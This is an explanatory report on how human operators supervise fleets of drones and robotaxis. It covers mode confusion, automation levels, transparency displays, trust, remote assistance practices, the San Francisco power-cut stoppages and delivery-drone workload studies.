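The surprises occurred mainly in abnormal situations when time was short, like the one at the gorge. The researchers picked events likely to expose problems and did not test a simpler cockpit for comparison, so the experiment can't show how many errors each extra mode causes. It does show that trained professionals can lose track of a single aircraft's automation.

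### Four drones at three levels

Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* that flexible automation has a drawback, because the supervisor must choose a mode and then keep track of which one is active. An operator supervising several robots has to do this for each one.

If each drone can be at one of three levels (approval, override or full authority), four drones have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible combinations, and five have 243. If each drone instead had three levels for each of four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), one drone would have 81 combinations and four would have more than 43 million.

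The operator only has to remember the current level of each drone, not all 81 combinations of levels, but even that is easy to get wrong. If the operator has a 90% chance of being right about each drone, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Automatic switching makes this harder because a drone's level may have changed since the operator last checked it.

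The combinations matter more to designers, who need to know whether any of them is dangerous. For example, drone 3 may be able to cross drone 4's sector safely while drone 4 is flying fixed lanes, but not while drone 4 is choosing new ones. Nobody can reliably check every combination by hand.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed a way to automate part of this work. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* describes both the machine and the operator's understanding of it as sets of states, with rules for moving between them. Software then searches for any sequence of events after which the two descriptions do not match.

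The rules for drone 3 contain a sequence of this kind. An operator who accepts the request at second 18 may remember the rule as "the decision is now mine", but the decision goes back to the drone at second 50. If the operator sends "ridge" at second 52, the drone may already be on its way to the valley. A search would list these steps, and the designer could then add a countdown to the screen or cover the time limit in training. But the method can only find differences from the mental model the designer wrote down, and a tired operator may misremember the rules in some other way.

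### Do displays of plans and reasons help?

Sarter and Woods report a remark by the researcher Earl Wiener that pilots of highly automated aircraft most often ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory organised their work on transparency around nearly the same questions. In their model, a display can show a machine's plan, then add the reasoning behind it, then the predicted outcome and its uncertainty.

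Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended a best plan and a second choice for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with the plan alone, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with both the reasoning and the expected outcome added. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent.

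As the display showed more, participants chose better between the plans and trusted the agent more, without an increase in workload or response time. This is encouraging for drone 3, whose software also lacks a fact that the operator has. If the display showed "valley preferred because of wind", the operator would more easily see that the software had not considered the jacket.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, got a very different result when they tested 24 US Army aviators on cockpit-like tasks. Software estimated each aviator's workload and either offered automation or imposed it. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or hid them. Each aviator completed four sessions.

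The transparent display increased workload and made people worse at monitoring the system and multitasking. With the opaque display, people were better at understanding the situation and projecting what would happen next. Voluntary handoffs helped people maintain their understanding when control switched. This was the strongest effect in the study, at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for the display's effect on awareness. Voluntary handoffs also led people to rely on the automation more appropriately and spend less time checking tasks it was already doing. Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust.

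The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Perhaps an explanation is least useful when the operator can't refuse the change, since it takes time to read and the operator has no decision to make.

The two experiments probably had different results because they used explanations for different purposes. Mercado's participants had to judge a plan, so the reasoning helped them do their main task. The aviators were busy with other tasks, so the explanation was one more thing to look at. If so, while the operator is choosing a route for drone 3, that drone should explain its own choice, but drone 4 should not explain every change in its search lanes. Vogl and colleagues similarly recommend showing explanations selectively or on demand. Neither experiment tested this with an operator whose robots were changing levels.

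Time pressure may also keep people from using the information on a display. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Mosier and colleagues in which airline pilots who were short of time decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the available cues. An explanation can't help drone 3's operator make a better choice if the operator skips it.

Operators can also learn what to expect from a planner by setting its priorities. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) had people supervise four simulated vehicles with an automated planner. Participants could tell it either to favour one objective or to weigh any combination of objectives equally. When using combinations, they were more aware of the situation, had more spare mental capacity, felt more confident and changed the planner's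 priorities less often. Mission results did not differ significantly, however, so a planner that suits its operator better does not necessarily improve performance.

### Trusting a robot that is usually right

An operator can know exactly how a drone works and still fail to predict when it will be wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated battle. An automated aid gave them either relevant facts, such as distances, or recommendations. The recommendations were a ranked list of every option, the top three options, or only the best one. The aid was right 80% of the time in some conditions and 60% in others.

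Correct recommendations helped people more than facts alone did. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with facts alone. The drop was especially large when the aid was right 80% of the time, presumably because people had come to expect correct advice. In the search, the operator may therefore be more likely to miss a mistake by a drone that has chosen well all morning. Showing wind speeds, distances and battery levels without a ranking would give the operator more work but might protect against this.

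Accuracy may still matter more than predictability. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, varied both in a computer interface that rearranged itself to suit the user. Increasing either made people more satisfied, but accuracy had the stronger effect on their performance and on how much they used the adaptive features. That result may not apply to drones, because a drone's wrong guess could put it in another aircraft's path, while an interface's wrong guess usually wastes only a moment.

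Other software can help operators form accurate expectations. Chen and colleagues review a study by Stubbs and colleagues in which some people used a "robot proxy", software that helped them plan and also supervised less capable exploration robots for them. These people performed better and understood the robots' capabilities more accurately than people without the proxy. However, the proxy also did some of their work, so they may not have performed better because of their better understanding.

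When commands take time to arrive, a display can show where the robots will be instead of where they were. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which people guided a simulated swarm to find targets. Communication delays made the swarm harder to control, and a predictive display helped remove this effect. The researchers also found evidence that operators sometimes do better when they let a swarm settle before giving it another command.

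### What the experiments measured

Of the eleven studies of operators and users mentioned so far, counting those by Kidwell and colleagues and by Hardin and Goodrich, only two measured at all directly how well people could predict what would happen. Sarter and Woods asked pilots when they expected a particular mode indication, and Vogl and colleagues tested whether aviators could project what would happen next. The other nine measured performance, workload, trust, confidence, satisfaction, general awareness or knowledge of the robots' capabilities. Gajos and colleagues deliberately varied how predictable the interface was, but they measured the effects of doing so, not how well people could predict it.

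Trust can be a misleading substitute for predictability. An operator may trust a drone without knowing what it will do next, or distrust it because it predictably makes poor choices. In Johnson's pooled analysis, trust was healthier when the operator's state or an event triggered a change in automation level and the system made that change transparent, but this doesn't show that people could foresee the change.

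None of the eleven studies asked someone supervising several robots to predict the next change of level, and none measured how well robots could predict the operator. A researcher could test the operator's predictions quite easily by pausing a simulation at random moments and asking the operator which drone would change level next, when, and why. The drones could record predictions of when the operator would step in, and the researcher could compare both sets of predictions with what happened.

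### What the remedies cost in time

Designers can make switching more predictable in several ways, but most of them take time from the operator or the robots. Even in the best case described earlier, Drone 3's operator has only two seconds to spare. The operator accepts the request at second 18 and sends a route at second 48, and the decision goes back to the drone at second 50.

Asking for the operator's consent prevents surprise changes most reliably, and Vogl and colleagues' results favour it, but asking takes time. If the software asked separately about raising the levels of drones 1, 2 and 4, and each answer took five seconds, the operator would choose drone 3's route at second 63, after the drone had to leave. A single question about all three drones would delay the choice to second 53, which is still too late. Sarter and Woods similarly object to requiring every member of a team to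 agree to every input, because automation is supposed to reduce the operator's burden.

Requiring consent also limits how many robots one operator can supervise. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* cites a finding by Cummings that this number, called fan-out, rises sharply when people manage by exception, stepping in only when necessary, instead of approving what the robots do.

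The operator can avoid the delay of approving each switch by consenting before take-off. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software that lets operators specify in advance when automation will take over a task, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did for US Army helicopter pilots. They would allow certain safety responses without any permission. An operator who consents in advance has to remember what they agreed to, perhaps hours earlier.

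**Advance notice** takes less of the operator's time but delays the change. With 10 seconds' notice, drones 1, 2 and 4 would start planning their own lanes at second 28 instead of second 18. Drone 3's request already gives notice without adding delay, because the drone has to wait for the operator anyway. CODA's controllers wanted five minutes' notice, which a drone could give before it reaches a cliff on the map but not before a cloud moves into its path.

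**A minimum time at each level** stops a drone from switching back and forth and gives it time to settle, which Walker and colleagues' swarms sometimes needed. But it can keep a drone at the wrong level. If the minimum is 60 seconds and the software raises drone 4's level at second 18, drone 4 keeps planning its own lanes until second 78, half a minute after the operator has finished with drone 3. This does little harm over open moorland but could be dangerous among cliffs. The limit should therefore apply only to automatic changes, so the operator can always lower a level immediately.

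Fewer levels leave the operator less to remember. Four drones with three levels each have 81 possible combinations. With two levels each, they have 16, and if all four always share one of three levels, they have only three. The operator spends less time tracking levels but may lose time elsewhere. Without an override level, for example, the operator would have to approve every route or let the drones choose with no agreed chance to stop them. Sarter and Woods recommend fewer and simpler modes, but recognise that customers want different features and that one method rarely suits every situation.

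Operators need time to read an explanation of each change. At four words a second, a 12-word explanation takes three seconds, so explanations for three drones would take nine, and the operator would miss the limit at second 50. A short tone could announce the change, with the explanation available on request. Sarter and Woods also suggest a history display, which would help an operator work out later how a drone reached its current level of automation.

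Miller argues that automation cannot save operators any work if they have to follow everything it does. In *Delegation and transparency* (2014), Miller proposes using the operator's instructions to decide what the machine should report. An operator who has told drone 4 to search the eastern slope already expects it to fly there, so the drone should interrupt only if it departs from that plan. In *Trust and Delegation* (2014), Miller compares the operator to an anaesthetist who supervises several subordinates, reviews their plans and gets regular updates, but lets them interrupt when something departs significantly from the plan.

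Detailed instructions make a subordinate easier to predict but take longer to give, and no instructions cover everything. For example, many drones automatically return to a fixed point if they lose the control signal. An operator who has sent drone 3 into the gorge and forgotten this setting may be surprised to see it coming back. Miller recommends that the machine point out such conflicts before it starts. Drone 3 could warn that it will probably lose its signal in the gorge, and the operator could then choose another route or place a second drone as a relay.

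The drones also need notice of the operator's plans. When the operator accepts drone 3's request, the software can send drone 4 both routes that drone 3 may take, and drone 4 can avoid both until the operator decides. Drone 4 may have to postpone a lane or two for about 30 seconds, but the operator doesn't have to do anything extra.

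## How do fleets in operation handle the switch?

Companies that run robots commercially give supervisors few levels of automation to keep track of. A robotaxi drives itself and contacts a person only when it meets something unusual. The person helps with that one decision, and the car then continues on its own.

### Advice and remote driving

Robotaxi companies distinguish between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person supplies information or suggests a path, but the car's software controls the steering, brakes and speed and can reject the suggestion. In remote driving, the person operates those controls.

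Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection than answering a car's questions does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report on the industry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay was enough to make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about four metres in that time. Someone who only confirms that a road is closed can safely answer half a second late if the car keeps checking its surroundings.

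Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice, and that the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. According to Motional's letter, a car that meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point stops and sends a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The remote agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the path is safe.

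In Miller's terms, the car starts with approval authority, because it proposes a plan and waits for the agent to approve it. But the agent's answer is only a recommendation, since the car can refuse it. In most laboratory designs, the person makes the final decision.

| Company | What the remote person can do | What the vehicle does without help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
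| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Stops in a safe position, where field staff can reach it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state if it loses its connection |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Looks for a place to pull over if it loses its connection |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Can pull over by itself |

Tesla's arrangement includes a lower level of automation. Its remote operators can change the car's path or destination and nudge it a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla's letter gives no default action for a request that nobody answers.

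Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training.

In nearly all these cases the car starts the switch. Waymo's agents don't watch cars for signs of trouble, and Tesla's operators can't connect to a car at will. The car lowers its own level of automation for one decision, and the level goes back up afterward. So the remote person doesn't have to watch the fleet for problems or remember to hand control back, two steps that slowed drone 3's operator. The weakness is that this method depends on the car detecting that it needs help.

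A car can also reject bad advice only if it recognises it as bad. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions. But Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This reverses the usual commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice from a machine.

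### How many cars per person?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, although some cars will be parked or charging. Half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

Other companies' figures come from less direct sources. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report, repeats a newsletter's summary of earnings calls. According to the newsletter, the Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and its competitor Pony.ai had 20. WeRide's ratio in Saudi Arabia was only three, so the ratio depends heavily on local conditions even within one company.

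None of these ratios is a fan-out in the earlier sense, because no agent has a fixed set of cars. A Waymo request goes to any free agent with the right training, who typically spends a few seconds on it and then returns to the pool. Pooling makes a large difference because if one person had 43 cars and two needed help at once, the second would have to wait, whereas with 70 people sharing 3,000 cars, someone else is usually free.

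How busy the agents are also depends on how often cars ask for help. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, an agent would be busy 28% of the time at one request per ride and 85% at three, well above the 70% at which performance fell in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. Waymo added in its letter only that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen.

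Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, which the company credits to better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total fell.

Zoox also adjusts the number of cars. It tracks how busy its remote staff are. When they have too much to do, it can bring in more people, move sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. The laboratory experiments mostly kept the number of robots fixed and changed what each one could do alone.

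In 2025, Waymo paid for an outside audit of its training and daily operations, which confirmed that its agents assist and do not drive. The audit gives some independent support to Waymo's description of the work but doesn't provide the missing numbers. After publishing his findings, Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote operations, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

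### The San Francisco power cut

A pool of agents works well as long as cars need help at different times for different reasons. On the evening of 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars had the same problem.

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off many of the city's traffic lights. According to Fortune (2025), people posted videos of Waymo cars stopped at dark signals, some in the middle of intersections. Waymo gave a short explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) and a fuller one in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which had asked what went wrong.

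Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the software also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer. Some signals were dark by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers began to slow. Some cars waiting at intersections added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service. It told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

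A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose the agents can answer 100 requests a minute. Waits last only seconds when 90 requests arrive each minute, but if the load rises by less than a quarter, to 110, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After 20 minutes, a new request has 200 others ahead of it and waits two minutes, and the wait keeps getting longer.

California also uses a two-minute threshold, defining a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least that length in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 of these stops. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars by hand. Waymo knew of two cases in which police, fire or other emergency staff had moved a car.

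The total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic and erratic drivers, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer or how long they waited. It also comes from Waymo. The videos and news reports independently confirm that cars stood still in intersections, but they don't provide a count. However, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The cars could therefore usually handle the situations for which they requested confirmation. Waymo said it had introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a fleet of this size. Waiting without a time limit does little harm when answers arrive in seconds, but it does a lot when hundreds of cars are waiting. Waymo's default of pulling over when the connection fails doesn't solve this, because a car can be stuck in a long queue while its connection still works.

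Pictures from that evening also show some robotaxis blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if the cars and the remote agents treat each car as a separate case, because the next car to get an answer may be stuck behind cars that are still waiting for one.

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which informs every car there of the outage and reduces the number of requests.

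The second change switches the level of automation for one type of decision across a whole region at once. A single action replaces hundreds of separate answers, much as one play can direct a whole team of drones. It also removes a check. An agent who wrongly confirms one crossing affects one car, but marking a region too widely or for too long could mislead every car inside it. Waymo doesn't say in its filing how many requests the change prevents.

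The search operator could do the same. If low cloud closed every gorge, four drones would send nearly identical requests. The operator could set one rule for all of them, such as taking the lower route wherever cloud blocks the way, and deal separately with drone 3, for which the lower route is a bad choice because of the jacket.

### Delivery drones

Delivery drones need less help along the way than cars do. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied pilots who supervise drones for the delivery company Wing. Researchers at Oregon State University designed the experiment with Wing and ran it on the company's simulator. The pilots monitored a map of the deliveries, a display of nearby crewed aircraft and a weather report for a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth.

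These pilots essentially choose between two levels, letting the system run or pausing operations. The drones respond to unexpected events without human help, so they keep flying if a pilot does nothing.

Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions. The simulator was set to keep 25 to 30 drones in the air in the first session and 80 to 100 in the second. In both sessions, one crewed aircraft flew near the drones, then two did at once, and finally bad weather called for a pause. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity, and asked the pilots to rate it.

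Overall workload did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots had good to very good situation awareness. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones.

The study doesn't rule out that supervising the larger fleet added to the pilots' load. The plot of eye movements for that fleet contains data from six pilots, so even a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance. Everyone supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, which could have hidden some of the extra load. The researchers also chose conditions they expected to make little difference and left harder ones for a second phase.

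The result is still plausible for this kind of work, because a pilot who pauses operations for high wind makes one decision whether 30 drones are flying or 100. In the fan-out formula, a drone that never needs individual attention adds almost no interaction time. The number of drones would matter much more if each one could get stuck separately and need the pilot's help.

The 80 to 100 drones were a simulator setting, not a legal limit. In the United States, operators have needed individual waivers for many flights beyond visual line of sight, where the pilot can't see the drone directly. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that a proposed rule, Part 108, would let qualified operators make such flights routinely.

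The Federal Aviation Administration published its proposal in August 2025. The agency sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 and must by law issue it by 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport official has indicated the final version will closely follow the proposal.

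Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. These aircraft would not appear on the display that Wing's pilots looked at most, which shows only aircraft that do broadcast. Because the pilot could not see a conflict coming, the number of drones and the pilot's workload would not matter much, and the drone and the other aircraft would have to avoid each other.

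### A hundred robots on a training ground

A military field exercise tested supervision of a much more varied team. OFFSET, a DARPA programme, funded large groups of ground robots and drones that could work together in towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of two trained commanders during the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and reported the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). Hamell and Walker work at SIFT, Miller's firm, and the method of control resembles the Playbook.

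The commander directed the robots alone, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. Before the mission, the team prepared a plan in several phases. The commander could start all or part of the plan, or order a single tactic, such as surveying a building. The commander could also choose the robots for a tactic or let software choose suitable ones nearby. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it, according to Oregon State University.

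The robots had default responses to common problems. A drone with a low battery could swap places with another without interrupting the tactic. If a simulated explosive or enemy disabled a drone, it flew back to the launch area and landed, while a disabled ground robot drove to a "medic" that could revive it. Buildings sometimes blocked radio contact, so the commander could not rely on reaching every robot at a given moment.

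The workload estimates combined sensor measurements of cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload with modeled values for visual workload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

This is better evidence about real robots than a simulation can offer, but it comes from only two people, and the team that trained them on its own system also carried out the evaluation. The estimates crossed the overload threshold frequently but stayed above it for an average of only 3.2% of the time, or just under two minutes in an hour. Those two minutes would hardly matter in a quiet phase, but they could matter during a decision like drone 3's, which takes only one minute in total.

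The commanders also had more levels to choose from than a robotaxi agent or a Wing pilot. They could command the whole group, a few robots or a single one, which is closer to what laboratory designs offer. They had this flexibility while working with a detailed plan, special training and full attention on one mission.

### What a safe default depends on

Most of these fleets rely on a default action that keeps a robot safe when nobody helps. Waiting can be hazardous in a working fleet. A truck that has pulled off the freeway can stay there for an hour, but a taxi that stops in an intersection immediately blocks other traffic, possibly including a fire engine. In laboratory studies, researchers often assume that a robot without an answer waits, and they measure how much work the team loses.

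The same action can therefore be a good default in one place and a bad one a few metres further on. A car that sends its request before entering an intersection can wait at the side of the road if there is room. Once it is in the middle, it must be allowed to finish crossing without an answer from the operator. For drone 3, landing on a ledge would be like pulling over. Hovering in front of the gorge is closer to stopping in the intersection, because the battery limits how long the drone can stay there.

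The fleets also handle overload differently from most of the experiments, in which the operator usually changes one robot's level of automation. Waymo suspended its service, Zoox can withdraw cars, and a Wing pilot can pause operations. These measures reduce the load whatever caused it, and nobody has to work out which robot can be trusted with more authority. They are easy to use when the work can stop for a while, as a taxi service can, although the company loses fares and strands some customers. They are harder to use in a mountain search, because the walker is still stranded while the drones are grounded.
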